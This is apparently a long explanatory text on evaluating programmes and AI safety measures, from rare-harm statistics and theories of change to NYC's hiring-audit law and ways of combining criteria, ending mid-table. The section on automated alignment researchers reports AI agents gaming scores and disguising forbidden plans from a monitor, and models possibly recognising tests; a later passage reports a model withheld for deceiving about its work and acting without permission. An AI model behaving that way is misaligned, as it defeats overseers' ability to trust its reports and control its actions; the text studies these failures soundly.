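A study of the same question on computers had a very different result. According to a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 57 novices with access to models, again mostly from mid-2025, were about four times as accurate on biological tasks as novices without them. The participants and models differed somewhat, but the most likely explanation is that models can more easily help people answer questions about a procedure than carry it out in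 a laboratory. Hong's result is more relevant to concerns about laboratory work, and the computer-based result is more relevant to concerns about planning.

Neither study tested newer models. Anthropic has since judged that Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and a trial of 2025 models can't confirm or refute that judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores and using human trials only for spot checks. That would be much faster, but without enough laboratory trials to calibrate them, forecasts based on written tests could easily miss the gap between knowing a procedure and performing it.

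### Which evaluation should come first?

Trials are expensive, and a small organisation can waste one on a product nobody uses. Abrol, Chia and colleagues therefore recommend four levels of evaluation for AI in foreign aid (*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*), and ask funders not to demand an impact study too early. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), the work of 30 experts, sets out a minimum for each level.

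| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | 30–50 test cases, a pass mark for each measure, expert review and at least one safety measure |
| Product | Do people use it and come back? | Counts of first-time and repeat users, interviews, and a test of an improvement |
| User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | One measure of behaviour, a short survey, an early warning of harm and an outside check |
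| Impact | Does it improve people's lives? | A comparison group of sufficient size, with the product frozen or its versions tracked |

The order makes sense for the benefits chatbot, because there is no point in measuring whether it keeps families out of debt if it invents deadlines or claimants close it after one message. But the minimum at the first level is very low. If the chatbot gets 80% of 50 independent test questions right, the 95% interval is roughly 69% to 91%, which is too wide to show whether it meets most pass marks. The second level can also mislead, because a claimant may return six times without getting the help they need, and one who gets a correct answer at the first attempt has no reason to come back.

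All four levels focus on the user. *Bringing implementation science to AI*, by the development research organisation IDinsight, argues that this leaves out the people and systems around the tool. It gives the example of an app that helps midwives spot high-risk pregnancies. The model may be accurate and the midwives may use it perfectly, yet women will still die if they have no transport or the hospital has no free beds. An impact trial would then find no effect, and people might wrongly conclude that the AI had failed.

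IDinsight's remedy is a *process evaluation*, which examines whether a programme runs as planned. Evaluators write down what each person must do for the tool to help, then use interviews, observation and records to find where practice differs from the plan. A process evaluation doesn't estimate the tool's effect, but it can explain why the tool did or didn't have one. IDinsight wants organisations to fix the problems it finds before they start an impact trial. This avoids wasting the trial's budget, but an organisation nervous about the trial could use it as an excuse to keep postponing, so a funder should agree on a deadline at the outset.

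The sequence also assumes that the product won't change much before it reaches the last level. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* treats the speed of change as an open research problem. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes a cycle. Once the product works, evaluators run an impact study to establish a baseline, test each change with quick experiments, and repeat the impact study when the product, its users or the world has changed enough. This suits the chatbot better than a single trial at the end, because the supplier will keep updating the model, even during an evaluation.

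*Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* is the British government's supplement to the Magenta Book, its handbook for evaluating policy. The handbook separates process evaluation from impact evaluation, and its usual designs also apply to AI. Departments can use randomised trials where they are feasible and quasi-experiments, such as difference-in-differences, where they aren't. Where no good comparison group exists, they can use *theory-based* methods, which test each step in the explanation of how a programme works.

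A government department can often randomise with little extra effort, because it can rarely launch a tool everywhere at once. Suppose the benefits agency has 60 offices and can support only 30 in the first six months. If a lottery picks the 30, the agency can compare mistakes on claims between the two groups of offices. Claims from the same office tend to be alike, so each adds less information than an independent claim would. With 100 claims per office, even a correlation of 0.02 within each office makes 6,000 claims worth about 2,000 independent ones. The comparison ends once the other 30 offices get the chatbot, so an agency that wants to know whether fewer families are in debt after two years has to keep some offices waiting that long.

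## Evaluating a safety measure against rare harm

An agency can compare mistakes on claim forms between two groups of offices because claimants make thousands of them. An evaluator of a measure against a rare disaster seldom has anything to count. Suppose cyberattacks black out a country's power grid once every 20 years on average, and a new security rule halves the risk. The chance of going five years without a blackout is about 78% without the rule and about 88% with it, so five such years would be almost no evidence that the rule works.

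### What a clean test record can show

Testers can run many trials in a short time. Suppose the benefits agency lets its chatbot read claimants' medical records and adds a filter to stop it from showing one person's record to another. Testers hold 300 conversations with the chatbot and see no such disclosure.

If the chatbot discloses a record in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of 300 conversations without a disclosure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but they can't rule out a rate just under that, which would mean nearly 10,000 disclosures in a million conversations.

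When the number of clean trials *n* is large, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean conversations. The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But a chatbot that discloses a record once in a thousand conversations would pass the 300-conversation test about 74% of the time.

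The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers ran 30 scripts ten times each, and the chatbot always responds to the same script in the same way, they have only 30 independent trials and an upper limit of nearly 10%.

The other assumption, that the trials resemble real use, is harder to satisfy. Testers may not think of two claimants who share a name and a date of birth. They may also behave like ordinary claimants, while a man looking for his former partner's address will keep rewording his question until something works. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Testers can imitate him by trying hard to break the filter, but their success rate then applies to determined attackers, not to the million ordinary conversations.

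### Writing out the links

When evaluators can't count the final outcome, they can examine the steps that should lead to it. A *theory of change* sets out these steps explicitly. For the filter, it might have five steps, each stated specifically enough to be proved false.

| Link | What could break it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Every reply passes through the filter | A new email feature bypasses it | Trace every route by which text leaves the system |
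| The filter recognises another person's record | The chatbot paraphrases or translates the record | Plant records in draft replies and count the misses |
| Staff correct the faults that the filter reveals | Alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads | Send test alerts and time the response |
| People who want the record can't easily get it elsewhere | They phone the agency and impersonate the claimant | Make test calls |
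| Fewer claimants come to harm | Most harm comes from leaks by staff | Investigate past cases |

Testing the links separately can produce a much tighter limit than testing the whole system. Suppose that, according to the agency's logs, the chatbot fetched the wrong person's record in 100 of the last million conversations. Testers then plant 300 wrong records in draft replies, and the filter stops them all. By the rule of three, the filter misses at most about 1% of wrong records, so it would let through at most about one of those 100. When the testers held 300 conversations with the whole system, the limit was about 10,000 disclosures per million conversations.

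The improvement depends on the filter catching real errors as reliably as planted ones. If the filter compares names, and two claimants are called Maria Garcia, their shared name could cause the chatbot to fetch the wrong record and the filter to miss the error. If half of the 100 errors were of this kind, the agency would have 50 disclosures, even though the filter had passed its test. Testers should therefore plant copies of the errors they find in the logs.

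Some links will remain untested, and doubts about them accumulate. An evaluator who is 90% sure of each of five independent links should be only 59% sure that all five hold. Showing that the filter catches planted records adds little confidence in the whole measure if the agency has never checked its phone line.

### Scriven's objection

Scriven thinks it is a serious misconception that evaluators should begin with an account of how a programme works, because this confuses evaluation with explanation. Doctors could evaluate aspirin without understanding how it worked, and an investigator can find out whether a faith healer's patients recover without taking a position on divine intervention. For problems such as juvenile delinquency, even the best experts may have no accepted explanation of why a programme works, and an evaluator who looks for one may run out of money before finding out whether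 the programme works.

He also argues that an explanation isn't enough. Someone can know how a programme produces its effects without knowing how large they are, or whether the good ones outweigh the bad.

The aspirin example works because people can observe the drug's outcomes. A patient knows within an hour or two whether a headache has gone, and doctors could give the drug to thousands of people. If people took aspirin to prevent something that affects one person in a million, doctors would have learned very little by watching their patients, and knowledge of how the drug acts in the body would have been some of their best evidence. The same is true of a filter against rare disclosures or a rule against blackouts. Where outcomes are common and quick to appear, Scriven is right that evaluators should measure them first and look for explanations later.

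His point about the size and direction of effects is harder to answer, because a programme can have a plausible theory of change and still do harm.

### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, prisoners serving long sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began meeting teenagers who had been in trouble with the law. The prisoners shouted at the teenagers and described the violence of prison life. A television documentary, *Scared Straight!*, made the programme famous by reporting that 16 of 17 teenagers had stayed out of trouble for the next three months. There was no comparison group, so viewers couldn't tell how many would have stayed out of trouble without the programme.

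The theory was that the visit would frighten the teenagers, that they would then associate crime with prison, and that this would deter them from their next offence. All three steps are plausible, and anyone who watched a session could confirm that the teenagers were frightened.

Anthony Petrosino and colleagues (2013) reviewed nine randomised trials of such programmes, with 946 participants, and pooled the seven that had usable figures on offending. The programmes raised the odds of offending by 68% (odds ratio 1.68, 95% interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 40% of teenagers would have offended without the visit, about 53% would offend after it. The ends of the interval correspond to 44% and 61%, so even the lowest estimate is an increase in offending.

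Programmes for young offenders usually help, but an evaluator who assumed the same of this one would have been wrong. *The 40-year debate* (Pappas and Dent, 2021) combined 48 meta-analyses and systematic reviews of programmes for young offenders and found an average correlation of −0.09 between taking part and reoffending. If the two groups are the same size and about half of the young people reoffend, that corresponds to a reduction of nine percentage points. *Juvenile delinquency, welfare, justice and therapeutic interventions*, a review of research from several countries, describes similarly poor outcomes for camps modelled on military training, which also rely on toughness.

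Because roughly half of the teenagers offended, seven fairly small trials were enough to detect that the programme increased offending. If the programme had been meant to prevent something that one teenager in 100,000 does, no feasible trial would have detected the same proportional increase, and the programme's supporters could have kept citing the teenagers' fear as evidence of success.

An evaluator of a measure against rare harm should therefore also write down how the measure could make things worse. Public-health researchers led by Chris Bonell (2015) call this a "dark logic" model. For Scared Straight, it might have included teenagers admiring the prisoners, or trying to prove to each other that they weren't afraid. The agency's filter might lead staff to give the chatbot access to more records than they would have risked without it. The evaluator can look for signs of these effects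 before the harm occurs, for example by recording what the teenagers say about the prisoners a week later or counting the records the chatbot can reach.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Many safety measures for AI systems consist of further training, and evaluators often judge them by changes in test scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to work on ten alignment failures, or ways a model departs from the behaviour its developers want. These included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the paper's three authors have ties to Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models can do safety research.

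For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a small openly available model, received a score and tried again. Chen and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before this training. They measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training closed. For example, a rise from 60% to 80% on a benchmark closes half the gap.

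Chen and colleagues combined the results on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 16%. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall, so the automated researchers couldn't succeed by improving on the easiest benchmark alone.

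They took other precautions against teaching to the test. They hid one benchmark for each failure from the automated researchers. Another AI system conducted behavioural audits, inventing new scenarios and trying to provoke the failure over up to five turns of conversation. On the hidden benchmarks, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The method chosen for further testing also did better in almost all the audits, and it worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the automated researchers optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

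The gains were often partial. For example, Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered for the failure of giving in to users' beliefs. Even with the full system, the runs closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had at most eight hours to write a proposal and never saw a result, while the automated researchers' winning score was the best of roughly 150. They acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer trial would let the people revise their ideas too.

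#### Side effects and cheating

To protect the models' other abilities, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They counted a drop as clear only if the trained model's whole confidence interval lay below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lower a score by about 11 points without being rejected. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. None of these drops was large enough for rejection, but a fall for all ten is unlikely to be chance, so the training probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

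That check also couldn't show whether fixing one failure had made another worse, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is a real possibility. In later runs on larger models, they had the automated researchers work on all ten failures together. They also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests or become more likely to recognise a test.

A monitor that read the records of 1,601 attempts by the automated researchers detected cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to hide it from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from an attempt in which the monitor detected cheating. However, the 2.4% counts only detected cases, and the monitor was itself an AI system, so the true rate may be higher.

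#### Does a better score mean lower risk?

The study found better test scores, including on tests that the automated researchers hadn't seen, but it didn't show lower risk in use. Chen and colleagues call their evaluations proxies for misbehaviour in deployed models, and they didn't check whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. The models may also have scored better on the audits because they recognised that they were being tested.

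The study is even further from showing lower risk of rare harm, because its design favoured common failures. Chen and colleagues used a model only if it scored below 90% on every safety benchmark for the failure, so that there was room to improve. Their benchmarks had about 200 questions on average. Even if a trained model had answered all 200 correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three. New or rare failures may have no benchmark at all, which leaves the automated researchers with nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues list this problem first among the ways such research could go wrong, and suggest training models to forecast failures that nobody has seen yet.

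The most striking experiment used a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the automated researcher, worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training but not most of it. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 reached an audit score of 65% using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit itself, and 65% was its best result, so the audit was no longer an independent check. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two models would be similarly safe in use.

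*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes what could happen when no good test exists. An AI system doing alignment research could produce work that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developers would then release a dangerous model because they wrongly believed they had made it safe. The paper sets aside cases where the AI sabotages the work or openly fails to find a solution. Undetected errors are a bigger problem for a theory of change about rare harm than for a benchmark, because a theory depends on judgements that nobody can check by counting failures.

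### A law on hiring algorithms

Evaluators of AI policies must also consider that people may not follow the policy. If a law seems to have little effect, an evaluator needs to know whether people ignored it or whether it wouldn't have worked even if everyone had complied. New York City's Local Law 144 shows how hard this can be to tell. Discrimination in hiring is not rare, but outsiders seldom see it, because rejected applicants don't know how an employer's software scored other people.

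Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to make hiring or promotion decisions in New York City have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. They must also notify applicants that they use such a tool. The audit reports an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group chosen most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

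According to the theory of change set out in *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), publication should help applicants avoid unfair tools and expose employers to federal enforcement, and both pressures should push employers and software companies towards fairer tools.

#### Did employers comply?

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

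These numbers suggest mass disobedience but don't prove it. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example when its score counts for more than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gave its scores more weight would need an audit. When an employer has posted nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law, had no covered tool or put the audit in an obscure part of its website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

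A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. City officials had found one problem when they reviewed the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

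In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. These were the employers most visibly trying to comply, so the 17 potential violations are not evidence about employers that published no audits. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that helps employers with AI audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but readers can easily check where the sample came from.

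The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had relied mainly on complaints, and its hotline had misdirected most test calls, so a lack of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

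The evidence therefore points to some non-compliance and very weak enforcement, although nobody knows how many employers broke the law.

#### Would the law have worked if they had?

The posted audits are a better test of the theory, because these employers had at least tried to comply. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but employers don't publish every audit. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Although the law was intended to expose unfair tools, the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish. An employer can reasonably fear that a bad ratio will help someone sue, and the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day may cost it less than losing a discrimination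 case.

The audits may also miss bias. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find by November 2024 and concluded that the audits were inadequate evaluations of bias, partly because information about applicants' race or sex was often missing. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. It also selects 10 of 40 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 40 are women, the true selection rate for women is 55 out of 140, or 39%, and the ratio drops to 0.79. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide ratios below 0.8.

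Audits of tools that score applicants compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the scores. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but men take nearly all the places in the top tenth. The ratio between the two groups' shares is 1.0, which indicates parity, yet an employer that interviews only the top tenth will see hardly any women.

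The step that relies on applicants looks no stronger. Trained students often couldn't find the audits or notices in half an hour, and confused them with privacy notices and diversity statements. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The law did change what one employer did. The company told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

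Better enforcement would produce more audits, including some with unfavourable results that employers now withhold, and this could strengthen the threat of lawsuits. But a median score still wouldn't reveal bias at the top of the range, and the reports still wouldn't be useful to applicants. The theory therefore seems to have failed in at least two ways that compliance can't fix. It is still unknown whether the law reduced discrimination, because none of these studies compared hiring before and after it, or between New York and a similar city.

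### Planning an evaluation

Suppose the benefits agency wants to know whether its filter protects medical records well enough. The evaluator could plan the work as follows.

1. Name the harm precisely. "A privacy failure" could include a misspelt address. "A claimant's medical record reaches someone with no right to see it" tells testers what to look for and allows two people reading the same transcript to agree on whether it happened.

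2. Map the links from the filter to the harm, together with the ways in which the filter could make matters worse. Then spend most of the budget on the links that are both testable and doubtful, which may not be the ones that are easiest to test. The filter's software may already have passed several tests when nobody has yet rung the phone line pretending to be a claimant.

3. Choose a comparison. Running the same attacks with the filter on and off shows what the filter contributes. The agency should also consider a chatbot with no access to medical records, since that would prevent these disclosures at little cost if most questions don't require them.

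4. Look for side effects and displaced risk. The filter might stop claimants from seeing their own records, so the evaluator should count those refusals too. If impersonators move from the chatbot to the phone line, the chatbot's record will improve while claimants are no safer. Someone should therefore track disclosures across the whole agency.

5. State in advance what result would count as failure. For example, the agency could write down that the filter fails if it misses any of 3,000 planted records or blocks more than 2% of claimants' legitimate requests. With no misses in 3,000 independent tests, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 0.1%. The agency should also decide what it will do if the testers find one miss and the engineers fix it. Repeating the test only on the cases that had failed would show that the engineers fixed those cases, so the agency needs a new set of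 planted records to find out whether the filter now meets the standard.

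## Combining findings into a verdict

The benefits agency specified in writing that its filter fails if it misses any planted record or blocks more than 2% of legitimate requests. Either failure rules a filter out, so the agency doesn't need to weigh its other results. But if two filters pass both tests, and one costs less while the other blocks fewer legitimate requests, the agency has sound findings but no verdict. Scriven calls the difficulty of combining factual findings with value premises the *synthesis problem*.

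### Weighted sums

Evaluators usually combine findings by giving each criterion a weight, scoring each option on each criterion, multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose the agency compares two chatbots this way, scoring them out of ten on each criterion, with a low price earning a high score for cost.

| | Effectiveness | Safety | Cost | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 4, 4, 2 |
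|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 9 | 3 | 8 | 70 | 64 |
| Chatbot B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 68 | 68 |

With the first set of weights, A gets 5 × 9 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 8 = 70 and wins by two points. If the agency moves one point of weight from effectiveness to safety, B wins by four. If all three criteria count equally, the chatbots tie. The test results are the same each time, so which chatbot the agency buys depends on the weights, which somebody has to justify.

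Weights set a rate of exchange between criteria, and that rate needs justifying. Weights of 5 for effectiveness and 3 for safety mean that the agency would give up five points of safety to gain three points of effectiveness. Saying that effectiveness matters a great deal doesn't justify that rate or any other. Occasionally a convention sets the weights. Scriven mentions a barbecue championship in Kansas City whose judges weight appearance, tenderness and taste equally. No such convention exists for benefits chatbots. The agency could show claimants pairs of imaginary chatbots, ask which they would rather use, and work out the weights from their choices, though taxpayers might choose differently.

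Scriven advises evaluators to weight criteria equally unless they have overwhelming evidence against it. Someone who is sure that one criterion matters more should start with a ratio of about 1.5 to 1 and almost never go beyond 2 to 1, because higher ratios are so hard to defend. The agency's first set of weights breaks this rule, since effectiveness counts two and a half times as much as cost. He also recommends testing weights on imaginary cases. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a chatbot that scores 10 for effectiveness, 0 for safety and 10 for cost would get 70 points and beat B, which few people would accept because the chatbot is as dangerous as the scale allows.

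Scriven considers the procedure invalid, however carefully people choose the weights. One problem is that value seldom rises in proportion to the score. Improving a chatbot's safety from 3 to 5 might prevent hundreds of families from losing their benefits, while going from 8 to 10 might hardly be noticeable, yet the formula counts both equally.

The scales also affect the result. Suppose A costs $100,000 a year and B costs $200,000, and the evaluator got their cost scores of 8 and 6 by subtracting a point from ten for every $50,000. If she had subtracted a point for every $200,000, the scores would have been 9.5 and 9, and B would have won by 74 to 73 with the original weights of 5, 3 and 2. A weight of 2 for cost therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many dollars a point represents.

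Several minor criteria can also cancel out a major one. If the evaluator adds four trivial criteria, such as the colour scheme, with a weight of 1 each, and A beats B by three points on each, A gains 12 points. That cancels B's advantage on safety, which is four points multiplied by a weight of 3.

### Bars, profiles and rubrics

A *bar* is a minimum on one criterion that no strength on another can make up for. If the agency sets a bar of 5 on safety, A is ruled out under both sets of weights, and it no longer matters which set is right. In Scriven's example, a job requires fluent Spanish, so a candidate who lacks it is ruled out whatever her other talents. He suggests checking the criteria with bars first, so that evaluators don't have to measure everything else about a candidate who fails.

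A candidate can pass the bar on every criterion and still fail overall. If the minimum is 5 on each of the three criteria, a chatbot that scores 5 on all of them passes, but the agency may also require an average of at least 6, which Scriven calls a holistic bar. He also describes a rare "high bar", where a good enough result on one criterion is sufficient for acceptance. For example, a university would have hired Einstein for his research even if he taught badly. It would be reckless to accept an AI system because it cleared a high bar on capability unless it had first cleared a minimum bar on safety.

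OpenAI seems to have applied a bar on safety, a minimum that strengths elsewhere can't offset, when it withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without the user's permission. A weighted sum with a very large weight on safety could have led to the same decision, so outsiders can't be sure how the company reasoned.

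The choice of bar also needs to be justified, because a bar of 3 would have kept A in the competition. With a bar of 5, a chatbot that scores 4.9 fails and one that scores 5.1 passes, even though the difference may be smaller than the measurement error. The agency should therefore decide in advance whether the estimated score or the lower end of its confidence interval has to clear the bar.

An evaluator can also report a *profile* instead of a total. A profile shows the result on each criterion separately, usually as a bar chart. Readers can see at once that A is effective, cheap and unsafe, and the evaluator doesn't have to defend any weights. This helps A's developers see what to fix, but it is less useful to an agency that has to sign one contract. Scriven says that when people need a single winner, the evaluator should usually draw up a second profile, of what the users need and how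 much, and use it to reduce the first profile to one scale.

A *rubric* is a set of standards for awarding each grade. It can cover a single criterion or a combination of criteria. The agency might use the following rubric for its overall verdict.

| Verdict | Required scores |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At least 9 for effectiveness and safety, and at least 7 for cost |
| Good | At least 7 for effectiveness and safety, and at least 5 for cost |
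| Acceptable | At least 5 for everything |
| Unacceptable | Below 5 for anything |

Under the rubric, B is good and A is unacceptable. The rubric contains no weights, but its author has still made value judgements, for instance that outstanding safety can't lift a chatbot above "acceptable" if its effectiveness is only 6. A claimants' charity can challenge these judgements more easily than it could challenge a weight of 3, because they are written in words. However, many options may get the same grade, and the agency will then have to choose among them some other way.

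In 1991, Scriven set out his alternative for ranking, *qualitative weight and sum*. The evaluator marks each criterion as essential, extremely valuable, very valuable or valuable, and rejects any option that fails an essential one. The remaining options earn a mark on each criterion, but never a higher mark than the criterion's own importance, so superb performance on a merely valuable criterion earns only a "valuable". The evaluator counts the marks of each kind without converting them into points, so many trivial advantages can't automatically outweigh a major one.

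Suppose one chatbot earns two "extremely valuable" marks and one "very valuable" mark, and another earns one of each. The first is better. But if the second had earned one "extremely valuable" mark and four "very valuable" marks, the method wouldn't produce a winner, because it has no rule for how many "very valuable" marks equal an "extremely valuable" one. The evaluator would have to compare what the marks stand for, such as fewer wrong deadlines or shorter waits, and argue for one chatbot over the other. This can be slow and may leave people disagreeing, but a formula could settle the matter only by assuming how much each kind of mark is worth relative to the other.

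### Does an explicit rule remove bias?

In 1997, Robert Stake and several colleagues objected that a rule for combining findings moves bias into the weights and standards rather than removing it. A manager who already prefers chatbot A can propose weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the resulting arithmetic will look neutral. They preferred an overall judgement that develops as the evaluator gets to know the programme.

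Scriven agrees that no general formula works, but he wants the evaluator to reason in explicit steps towards a conclusion. He argues that judging each criterion separately limits two common errors. One is the halo effect, in which a single impressive feature influences the judgement of everything else. The other is seeing what one hopes to see in a mass of data, which he calls the Rorschach effect. Scriven also argues that even if everyone is biased, it doesn't follow that every group is. Experts with a wide range of political and ethical views can still reach conclusions that other people have good reason to consider objective.

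Stake's group were right that bias goes into the weights, but it does less harm there than in an overall impression, because anyone can change the weights and check the result. Replacing the manager's weights with 4, 4 and 2, for example, changes the winner. An evaluator can also report how fragile the result is. Moving a third of a point of weight from effectiveness to safety would make A and B tie, so A's two-point lead is not a reason to buy it.

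The protection works best if the agency sets its weights and thresholds before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise the manager can try several sets and publish the one whose result he likes. If a rule agreed in advance produces an absurd winner, the agency should change the rule, but also publish the original result and explain what was wrong.

### Cost-effectiveness

Evaluators often divide a programme's cost by its effect, which avoids having to weight the two. Suppose the training scheme that raised employment by 7 points costs $1,000 per person. Training 100 people then costs the government $100,000 and leads to seven more of them having jobs, or about $14,300 per extra job. A shorter job-search course costs $300 per person and raises employment by 3 points, or $10,000 per extra job, so it seems the better buy.

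The answer changes if the government asks what it would gain by switching from the course to the training. It would pay $700 more per person for another 4 percentage points, or $17,500 for each additional job. Economists call this the *incremental cost-effectiveness ratio*. It is higher than the average cost per job of either programme because the course produces the first three jobs per hundred people cheaply.

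Whether the further jobs are worth $17,500 each depends on what else the money could do. If the government has $300,000 and plenty of people are eligible, the course is the better choice, because putting 1,000 people through it would produce 30 extra jobs, while training 300 people would produce 21. If the government has $1 million and only 1,000 people are eligible, training them all would produce 70 extra jobs. The course would produce 30 and leave $700,000, so it is the better choice only if the government can spend that money on something at least as valuable as the other 40 jobs.

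A programme that has little effect can also have a low ratio. A text message that costs $10 per person and raises employment by 0.2 percentage points has a ratio of $5,000 per job, half that of the course, but only two more people in every 1,000 would have a job. The ratio also counts only one outcome. It treats a permanent job and a six-month contract alike, and leaves out whether trainees took jobs that other people would have got.

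The training's effect is also uncertain. Its 95% interval ran from about 1 to 13 points, so each extra job could cost anywhere from about $7,700 to $100,000. Reporting only $14,300 makes that cost seem far more certain than it is.

Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on every outcome so that evaluators can subtract costs from benefits. This lets them compare programmes as different as a training scheme and a vaccine. But the money values then act as weights, and a money value for a privacy violation or a death is at least as hard to justify as a weight of 3.

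### Grading the evidence separately

A chatbot might get its 9 for effectiveness from a well-run trial or from the supplier's own demonstration, and the total would be the same either way. Adding "quality of evidence" as a fourth criterion is a poor remedy, because a chatbot that excellent trials had shown to be useless would earn points for the quality of those trials.

Medical researchers handle this with GRADE, a system they began developing in 2000 for reviews of treatments and for clinical guidelines. They estimate the size of an effect, then separately rate their certainty in the estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials traditionally starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have flaws likely to bias the results, if their findings conflict, if the estimate is imprecise, if the people,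 treatments or outcomes differ from those in question, or if researchers probably left unfavourable studies unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

Under GRADE, the training scheme's 7-point effect starts at high certainty because it comes from a randomised trial, but its wide interval might lower the rating to moderate. The rating might drop again, to low, if the government wants to run the scheme in a region with a different labour market. The course's 3-point effect might come from six consistent trials and keep its high rating. The government would then be choosing between a larger, less certain effect and a smaller, more certain one, which describes the choice more usefully than $14,300 against $10,000.

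The laboratory trial that compared novices with and without AI shows why it matters to separate the estimated effect from the certainty of the evidence when judging dangerous capabilities. The trial found almost no effect on its main outcome, but there were few successes and the models were old, so it provides only low certainty about current models. A regulator told "probably no effect" would make very different decisions from one told "we can't tell".

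GRADE also separates the strength of a recommendation from the certainty of the evidence. To decide the strength, guideline panels also consider the balance of benefits and harms, how patients value them, and the cost. Panels should rarely make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence, except in recognised cases such as a risk of catastrophic harm.

### Composite indexes of AI models

Many people choose AI models by a single number that combines several benchmarks. One of the best-known is the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis (2026) calls its "synthesis metric". In June 2026 the company updated several of the tests, dropped one and gave more weight to *agentic* tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools.

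Further changes followed in September. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* traced their effect on the scores of two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Version | Changes to the tests | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
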